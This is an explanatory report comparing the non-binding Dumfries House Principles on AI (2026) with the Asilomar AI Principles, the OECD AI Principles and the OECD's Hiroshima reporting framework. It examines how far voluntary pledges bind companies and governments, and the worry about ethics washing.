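# The Dumfries House Principles on AI: how they were received and how they compare with earlier AI principles

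## What the Dumfries House Principles are and what non-binding principles can do

The Dumfries House Principles are ten voluntary statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026, and King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors that day. The work began in September, when the King brought people from technology, government and civil society to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). Ditchley then ran confidential discussions over the autumn to develop the text, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants came from Google DeepMind,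 Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, and from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy.

No law requires anyone to follow the Dumfries House Principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer on a small news site, says that the principles are not binding, that they carry no penalties, and that no body checks whether companies follow them. The Ditchley Foundation says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". It offers values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their own choices, according to Constantin (2026) in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. There is little doubt that the principles are non-binding, since a charity cannot make law and Ditchley has announced no contract. However, on the day of the launch, LaCasse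 called their binding nature unclear in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The King contributes by bringing people together. He can speak about a subject in general terms, but he does not make policy. By constitutional convention, a British monarch stays out of party politics and acts on the advice of ministers, who answer to Parliament. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributes the King's ability to attract people partly to the glamour of royalty and partly to Britain's position as an early AI pioneer that is not competing with the United States and China.

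### Principles, commitments, recommendations and laws

Lawyers call this kind of text "soft law", meaning a published norm that no court or regulator can enforce as it stands. The term covers several quite different kinds of norm.

A principle is a general statement of value or aim that leaves open what anyone must do. For example, one of the ten Dumfries House headings is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", where the frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone who agrees with this still cannot tell from it whether a developer should postpone a release, test for another month or carry on as before.

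A commitment is a promise by a named party to do something specific enough for others to check. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #83* (2026) that the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made several commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force now expects the developers to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. After the December date, anyone can check whether a given company has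 found an outside evaluator.

States that jointly adopt a recommendation through an international body accept a political duty, but not a legal one, to act on it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 that advises governments to invest in AI research, among other things.

A law binds people whether or not they agree with it, and an authority can punish those who break it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, forbids certain kinds of social scoring, in which a system rates people by their behaviour and others then treat them badly because of the rating. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine.

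Labels are a poor guide to whether a text is legally binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the White House accord in both ways, but calling a voluntary accord "morally binding" has no legal effect.

A signatory is a person, company or state that has formally put its name to a text; helping to draft it is not enough. Press accounts disagree on whether the Dumfries House Principles have any signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, wrote that the principles carry no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support", not formal endorsement. These last two are minor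 outlets, and KBY Technologies' account is second-hand, but Ditchley's own announcement also suggests that no firm signed. It refers to participants and contributors, and the one developer it quotes, George Osborne of OpenAI, says only "we welcome" the principles. As of 6 December 2026, two days after publication, "participant" is therefore a safer term than "signatory".

### How a text without legal force can have effects

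A principle that nobody can enforce matters only if people use it. The simplest way to use it is to quote it. If a company publicly associates itself with a standard and later does something the standard rules out, a journalist, campaigner or politician can point out the contradiction. The company then has to defend its conduct, change it or accept the embarrassment. Thesis9 gives two examples: a company that welcomed the principles might build a system with no route of appeal to a human being, or aim manipulative design at children.

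Both cases work because the text contains more than ten headings. Each heading reportedly comes with "practical implications". One, which Thesis9 places under accountability, calls for people to be able to appeal to a human when AI has played a part in the gravest decisions, such as those about their health, education, security or treatment by the justice system. A critic could do much less with the headings alone. KBY Technologies complains that almost any product can meet the description "safe, honest, and transparent by design", because nobody has said what the test is.

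Regulators occasionally use a company's public statements against it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that broke their published privacy promises. In these cases it enforces the ban on deception rather than the promise itself, so the promise has to be specific enough for someone to show that it was false. That would be hard to show if a company had only said that it welcomes prudence.

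A shared text can also give negotiators common terms. Two governments, or a government and a company, need to understand their terms in the same way when they negotiate about AI, and a short document that everyone has already read saves some of the argument. This effect is slow and hard to trace, but it doesn't depend on anyone complying with the text. An official who is writing guidance on "human accountability" two years from now may take the phrase from the nearest respectable source. Shared words can also hide disagreement, because two parties can both call themselves "human-centred" and not find out that they mean different things by it until they have to decide a case.

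Soft law has more force once organisations copy it into their own rules. For example, the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as ethical guidance for doctors who do research on people. The declaration is not a law, but ethics committees apply it and medical journals ask authors to confirm that they followed it, so a researcher who ignores it may have trouble getting a study approved or published.

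For AI, the natural places to copy a principle into are purchasing contracts and developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system could write a right of human appeal into the contract, and the supplier would then have to provide it under ordinary contract law. KBY Technologies suggests watching for companies that cite the principles when they change a product or policy. In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave engineers the job of putting principles into practice. He said this includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

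Finally, non-binding principles can influence legislation. In 1980 the OECD adopted privacy guidelines that had no legal force, and in 1988 Australia's parliament cited them in the preamble to its Privacy Act. Legislators have a practical reason to borrow such principles, since a company will find it awkward to oppose a bill containing ideas it has publicly welcomed. The White House accord could also lead to law, as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as leaving scope for future federal legislation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's coming G20 presidency to press for international "guardrails" on AI. His project is separate from the King's, and Thesis9 points out that any binding rules would have to come from governments and parliaments.

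### Ethics washing

A pledge can also improve a company's image without changing what it does. Critics call this ethics washing, after greenwashing, in which a company advertises a concern for the environment that its actions do not match. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, after serving on the expert group that wrote them.

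The worry has two parts, and the first is about image. Customers, employees and officials cannot easily see how carefully a company tests its models. If endorsing a principle is no harder for a careless company than for a careful one, both will endorse it. The endorsement then won't help outsiders tell them apart, though it may well improve their opinion of both. KBY Technologies expects other bodies to announce their support for the Dumfries House Principles in the coming weeks, and remarks that this would be easy and reveal little.

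The other part of the worry is that voluntary schemes delay legislation. Legislatures have limited time, and a voluntary scheme gives ministers a reason to wait and see whether it works. After the September accord, Duball reported that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework for the major developers. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't prove it, because the Trump administration might have declined to regulate anyway.

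Self-regulation has some advantages. Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and they can agree on a text quickly. The Dumfries House group took about eleven weeks, whereas a statute can take years. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) judges the White House accord to be in many ways a positive step, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

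Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, defended the principles on other grounds, valuing the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). His company took part in the drafting, so his view is not disinterested. If principles and regulation do different jobs, publishing principles need not delay regulation. But whatever the drafters intended, an official looking for a reason to put off a bill can use a statement of values as readily as a code of practice.

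One side claims that the company would have behaved differently without the pledge, and the other that parliament would have acted sooner. A company can keep a promise without changing anything if it promises what it already does, so a high rate of kept promises is weaker evidence that pledges change behaviour than it seems.

### Five questions for any pledge

Some non-binding texts are much easier to use, and much harder to hide behind, than others. The difference shows in who wrote the text, whom it addresses, how specific it is, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

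Companies that help write a standard know what is feasible, but they also have a reason to keep it mild. Thesis9 describes the Dumfries House text as closer to a code of values that companies helped draft than to a negotiated settlement like Magna Carta. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot compare the final wording with proposals that participants dropped.

It is hard to hold anyone in particular to a duty that falls on everybody. The Ditchley Foundation writes of limits "against which we might judge our choices", where "we" could include developers, governments and the general public. The White House accord has six names on it, which makes it clearer who is responsible for keeping it.

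The more specific a principle is, the more likely two honest people are to agree on whether it has been breached. According to ABC News, the Dumfries House text gives developers a duty to address "potential existential risks", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A developer could claim to be doing so by employing a thousand researchers or by publishing a web page. The right of appeal to a human being is much more specific, but someone would still have to decide which decisions count as the most consequential.

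No company, outside auditor or government is responsible for checking whether the Dumfries House Principles are followed, though journalists and campaigners may choose to do it. The companies in the White House accord are supposed to have outside evaluators and compliance committees, whose usefulness will depend on who appoints them and what they are allowed to see.

The consequences of a breach can range from a fine to a lost contract to bad press. This question is separate from the other four because a text can do well on those without specifying any consequences. The White House accord names companies and sets concrete tasks and deadlines, but LaCasse reported that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline. A company that breaches the Dumfries House Principles risks only its reputation.

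## 2017: the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 non-binding statements about how people should research, build and use AI. They came out of a January 2017 conference at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on how to end a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, an early form of genetic engineering. They settled on ways to contain the new organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health built these into its funding guidelines in 1976, as Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong*. Laboratories had to follow the rules to get the funding, but the Future of Life Institute had no comparable hold over AI companies.

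### How a candidate became a principle

The Institute's staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and listed the views they found on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, cut the list down to a set of candidate principles and sent it to the people they had invited, who suggested changes and additions. At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, reworded others and sometimes left competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

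The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) has just over 150 names. If all of them answered the survey, about sixteen people could block a wording. Passing such a high threshold shows real agreement, but the threshold also favours wordings that few people could object to.

Many of the people who went on to run the leading AI companies attended the conference, including Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman from DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the conference's five sponsors, spoke on a panel.

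Anyone could sign the principles afterwards, and more than 1,500 people had done so by the end of January, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part. The counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now stands at 5,720, while an older passage on the same page gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as signatories. Apart from California's legislature, the signatories it names are individuals, so Hassabis's signature committed him personally, but it is much less clear that it committed DeepMind.

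### What the 23 principles cover

The first five principles, under "Research Issues", concern the aims and funding of research and relations among researchers. The next thirteen, under "Ethics and Values", deal with safety, responsibility, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", are about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2017.

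Under Principle 5, race avoidance, teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Competition encourages corner-cutting because a company that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month's lead. Each company therefore has a reason to shorten its tests, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested properly. This principle at least specifies who should act, whereas most of the 23 describe what AI should be like without specifying who has to make it so.

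Under principle 7, failure transparency, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. The principle doesn't specify who should be able to find out, or whether a developer may release a system whose workings nobody understands. Under principle 8, which is more specific, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, found both "much too narrow", because many actions of advanced systems would be too subtle for people to notice. An inquiry into harm can start only after somebody notices it. Hibbard wanted transparency about the purpose of advanced systems and how they pursue it.

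Under Principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A hospital board that chose to hand all its triage to a machine would satisfy this principle, even if patients had no human to complain to.

Two of the principles are that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" and that the prosperity it creates should be shared broadly. Neither specifies a mechanism, such as a tax or a right of access, so people with opposite views on redistribution could sign both.

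Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed, told the Future of Life Institute that the immediate worry was "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. This principle did lead to a commitment. In 2018 Musk and DeepMind's three co-founders signed a pledge not to develop such weapons, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge to Not Develop* (2018). The pledge could not bind the armies that buy weapons. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty, the Institute reports.

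Principle 19, the capability caution, is about what people should believe more than what they should do. Because experts disagree, it advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told the Institute that this one "bothers me". He read it as a hint that superhuman AI was close, and he thought job losses and terrorists' use of AI were more pressing. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied in effect that cryptographers plan for the worst case by default, and that AI safety researchers should do the same because they lose little if they overestimate AI. Yampolskiy's argument has held up better than Weld's worry about timing, although preparing for the worst case does take money and attention from other problems.

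Principle 22 covers AI systems that recursively self-improve, with each version designing a better one, or that copy themselves. If this could rapidly increase their quality or number, they "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The wording is firm, and only two of the other 22 principles use "must": those on catastrophic risks and limits on people's liberty. But the principle doesn't define strict measures or specify when a system that helps write its successor's code is covered.

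### California's endorsement

In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles. The record of the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) shows that Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced it in April, the Assembly passed it in June, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August. The resolution's text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Its only instruction is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to the resolution's author.

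The Institute described the resolution as "legislation" but acknowledged that the principles create no enforceable policies. The resolution did not require developers to do anything differently, and a text that imposes no obligations is easier to pass unanimously. Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement in 2023, when a California Assembly committee judged in its analysis that the principles were as relevant as before. The Assembly voted 74 to 0 for the new resolution, but it then stayed in a Senate committee, according to the California Legislature's record of *ACR 96* (2023).

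### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute itself made the most prominent later use of the Asilomar principles, in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier, for at least six months. Its second sentence repeats principle 20, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and its third adds that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

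The letter, however, made several demands that do not appear in the Asilomar principles. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, with a set threshold and minimum duration, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed at first, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The total later reached 31,810. Altman did not sign, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Two months later, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority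 but did not ask anyone to pause.

No leading laboratory stopped, and six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. Outside the laboratories, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers on the social effects of AI objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

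### Signatories as competitors

Musk had explained the difficulty in 2017, saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a rival that is racing "will crush you" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*). People who had discussed race avoidance together at the conference later ran rival companies. In 2023, within months of signing the pause letter, Musk launched xAI, an AI company with the stated aim of understanding the universe and preventing human extinction (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis came to lead Google's merged AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Suleyman became head of Microsoft's AI division.

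Principle 5 opposes cutting corners on safety but doesn't forbid competition, so this isn't necessarily a breach. To show one, a critic would need an agreed safety standard, which the principles didn't supply, and evidence that a company fell below it because of a rival. Amodei or Musk could also argue that a more careful developer at the frontier makes the race safer, and nothing in the text contradicts that.

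Support from company leaders declined as the requests became more specific. Principle 23 had asked only that people develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for the benefit of all humanity. In 2025 the Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Futurism's *Steves Unite* points out that Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk did not sign. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a reference page on these texts, also notes that the signatories changed along with the ideas.

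### Criticisms and replies

Blue and Hogan, who teach at Canadian universities, object first to who wrote the principles. The conference was invitation-only, many attendees had money or careers at stake in AI, and the public could read the result but had no part in setting the agenda. The biochemist Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, had warned in 2008 that self-governance by scientists works only while publicly funded researchers lead a field, and that it is "too late" once corporate scientists dominate.

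Blue and Hogan get some details wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, several times the number on the Institute's list, and they say Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, was absent, though she is on the list. Kate Crawford, another critic, spoke on a panel, as did officials of the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. In *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute defends its method by saying that meetings of experts from industry and academia "can significantly improve common understanding", and it stresses that economists, lawyers and philosophers took part as well as AI researchers. That answers a complaint about narrow expertise but not the complaint about democracy, because a philosopher invited by the organisers represents the public no more than an engineer does. The lack of public representation may also have affected the content,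 since none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, which researchers had already documented in automated systems by 2017.

Critics called the principles vague within days of publication. In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) described them as "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Maynard had been at the conference. Blue and Hogan later gave examples of the vagueness, such as Principle 12, which offers people control over the data they generate but omits the data that others collect about them.

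Defenders largely conceded the point and asked for time. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said in Gizmodo's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* that the group was setting standards for "a field that has no cohesive identity". Walsh called the principles "just a start" and "a work in progress", and the Institute began a series of articles inviting debate on each one. The lack of later revision weakens this reply. The wording on the Institute's page today matches the wording California endorsed in 2018, apart from a comma or two. In April 2026 a separate group of more than 100 experts met at the same venue and produced new principles on AI in nuclear and biological security, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). These share the Asilomar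 name but do not update the 2017 text.

Nobody checks whether signatories comply, and supporters saw this problem early. Susan Craw, an AI professor whom the Institute interviewed about race avoidance, expected it to be "quite difficult to police", except through people accepting the principle. Lin answered that researchers had to develop a cooperative culture before anyone could expect them to avoid a race. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE argued that careful companies would also make better products and earn more trust, which would offset part of the cost of safety.

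By 2026 some evidence supported Lin's view that attitudes could change, but not the hope that this would be enough. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman spoke of having discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The laboratories maintained that none of them could risk slowing down alone. The employees therefore asked Washington to back an international framework that could limit the pace for everyone.

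## 2019 to 2024: the OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles are ten statements that 42 governments adopted in May 2019. Five are values for anyone who builds or uses AI, and five are recommendations to governments. The OECD's adherents are states, which can spend money and pass laws, whereas the Asilomar signatories were individuals.

### What the governments agreed to

The principles are a Recommendation of the OECD's Council, on which member governments sit. The Council can also pass Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation creates only a political duty. The OECD expects governments that adhere to it to "do their best to implement" it, according to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but nobody can penalise a government that does very little.

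The duty to report on implementation falls on the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. The Council first told the committee to report within five years. The 2024 revision requires another report within five years and at least one every ten years after that. Governments supply much of the material. Twice a year, the OECD surveys officials in about 70 jurisdictions about their new AI policies, according to its five-year implementation report (OECD, 2024). The Asilomar principles had no equivalent reporting process.

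The same committee began the drafting in May 2018, when it agreed to set up a group of experts. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their final document into a draft Recommendation and approved it in March. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 22 May.

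The first adopters were the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to Ethnos' *Greece and another 41 countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. Less than three weeks later, the G20 group of large economies, which includes China, India and Russia, took up the same text. In its annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five values but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. Diplomats use "takes note" to acknowledge a text without agreeing to it, so the G20's support was weaker for the recommendations than for the values.

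G20 leaders welcomed these "non-binding G20 AI Principles" at their Osaka summit later that June and said the principles came from the OECD's text. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) said the leaders' declaration did not detail the principles, but thought the endorsement important enough to follow up.

### The five principles for everyone

Under the current wording of the principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, people with a stake in AI should pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment. Like Asilomar's principle of shared prosperity, the principle doesn't specify who should pay for this.

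The principle on human rights and democratic values applies to "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in a system's life, from design to retirement. They should respect the rule of law, privacy, labour rights and equality, and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight. The principle also mentions discrimination, which the Asilomar text does not. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications should therefore check whether the system marks women down, and should have someone who can overrule it. In many countries the law already forbids such discrimination, so part of this principle restates companies' existing duties.

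The principle on transparency and explainability is more specific. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. They should get a plain explanation of the data and reasoning behind a result where this is "feasible and useful". People harmed by a result, such as being refused a loan, should get enough information to challenge it, though the principle does not specify who should hear the challenge.

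The principle on robustness, security and safety is that AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable" risks, in normal use or under foreseeable misuse. It doesn't define "unreasonable". Under the accountability principle, AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep records that let others trace a decision to its source, and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.

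Three of the five principles include the qualifier "consistent with the state of the art" or a close variant. This keeps the text current as methods improve, but it also excuses developers where no good method exists. For example, researchers still cannot fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so a developer who offers only a partial explanation may well comply with the principle.

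None of the ten statements deals with AI far beyond human ability or with races between developers, both of which the Asilomar principles covered.

### The five recommendations to governments

The OECD AI Principles recommend that governments consider long-term public investment in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy, and in AI research, including research on AI's social and legal effects. Governments should also help people and companies get access to data, computing power and network connections. The Principles suggest data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it concerns.

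Under the OECD AI Principles, governments should let developers test systems in controlled settings before wider use, and should review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". They should train workers for changes in the labour market and support those who lose their jobs. They should also cooperate on technical standards and ways of measuring progress.

Many of these recommendations are easy to meet. For example, a finance ministry can meet a recommendation to consider a research programme even if it then rejects the programme. None of them requires a government to ban a use of AI or create a regulator.

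### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The 2019 definition of an AI system covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. It described a credit-scoring program well but was a poor fit for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and whose objectives may be implicit in its training.

In November 2023 the Council changed the definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce, which can include content as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The Council also made clear that input can come from machines as well as people, and that some systems keep changing after release.

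A wider revision followed in May 2024. When announcing it, the OECD (2024) cited the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI and the problems these raised for safety, privacy, intellectual property and the reliability of information. The implementation report had found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but in need of updates. The committee responsible for the Recommendation oversaw that assessment, so the favourable verdict is weaker evidence than the list of gaps.

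The main addition on safety calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or start to behave in undesired ways. This is easiest to apply to a system that runs on one company's servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer switch off every copy. The wording allows for such cases because the mechanisms need to be in place only "as appropriate".

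Other additions responded to convincing fakes that had become easy to make. AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies and, where technically feasible, have mechanisms to protect the integrity of information. They must respect freedom of expression in doing both, and the Council left it to others to settle conflicts between the two aims. The Council also extended the safeguards to deliberate and accidental misuse, and asked governments to make their rules work together because so many were now writing their own. It made environmental sustainability an explicit aim because the issue had grown in importance since 2019.

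The OECD's overview page gives the current number of adherents as 47, five more than in 2019. The additions are Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine and the European Union. The figure may be out of date, because it is the same as in May 2024 and Saudi Arabia has joined since then. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts ten adherents from outside the OECD's membership, whereas the OECD listed eight such countries at the end of 2023.

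### How the definition entered law

The definition of an AI system is the part of the Recommendation with the clearest legal effect. According to the OECD's implementation report, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law both adopted the 2023 version. The Act's wording differs only slightly. The OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definitions in rules or guidance.

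A legal definition of AI determines which products the rules cover. If two jurisdictions define AI differently, a company's software may count as AI in one and not in the other, and the company has to pay lawyers to work out which. Legislators also avoid an argument by adopting a definition that dozens of governments have already accepted. The timing helped, since the OECD finished its revision while EU negotiators were still settling the text of the Act.

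But the definition doesn't set rules for conduct. The EU's legislators took it from the OECD to describe what they were regulating, and worked out the duties, bans and fines themselves.

Some governments used the principles as well as the definition. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the principles, and the OECD found that the general AI principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect them. The influence is plausible, since anyone can compare the texts, but it was mostly on strategies and guidelines, which are soft law like the OECD principles themselves.

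### Tracking what governments do

In February 2020 the OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory, a public website with a database of national AI policies. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the 46 countries that then adhered to the Recommendation, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had a national strategy.

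It is hard to tell how much of this the principles caused. A few countries had AI strategies before the OECD adopted its principles, and the rise of chatbots would have pushed ministers to act anyway. About 170 of the initiatives came from jurisdictions that had not adhered to the principles. The database also records what governments say they have launched, and some of those initiatives may not have worked. The implementation report describes arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare".

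The database is still useful because a journalist or opposition politician can compare what a government has reported with what it promised. No such record exists for the people who signed at Asilomar.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD later applied the same method to companies. In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the spread of generative AI. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations applied the code.

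The resulting framework opened in February 2025. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a 2026 study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, the framework had 39 questions in seven sections, and organisations published their answers on the OECD's site. Only organisations in OECD countries, in members of a related partnership or in jurisdictions that adhere to the Recommendation could take part. This ruled out developers in China.

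Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports by late November 2025, and the OECD counts 25 for the whole year. Nine of the 24 came from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported, but Meta and xAI did not. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, a Korean preparatory school's to 14 and Anthropic's to 10.

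The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical, finding that most answers were general and hard to verify, and that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. They also found that some large developers, which could have given the most detail, referred readers to their own published documents instead.

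Companies may do some of what they describe in these voluntary reports because the law requires it. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has simpler questions, some with boxes to tick, and it separates organisations that develop models from those that only use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI (OECD, 2026). According to its *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD received 31 reports between June and September, more than in all of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, so those who pledged still have time.

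The new questions make some gaps easier to see, although nobody has checked the answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or running software with little supervision. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of these 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than just the model.

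### Are the principles too broad?

Governments with opposed policies have all been able to adopt the OECD's principles. HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence* records that the first Trump administration endorsed them in 2019. The European Union also adhered and has since passed a detailed AI law, while the United States has kept to self-regulation for its major developers. Both can cite the recommendation on regulation, Washington by stressing "innovation" and Brussels by stressing "trustworthy". Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has adhered to a text that calls for respect for democratic values. If all these governments can say they follow the principles, a citizen will struggle to use the principles against any of them.

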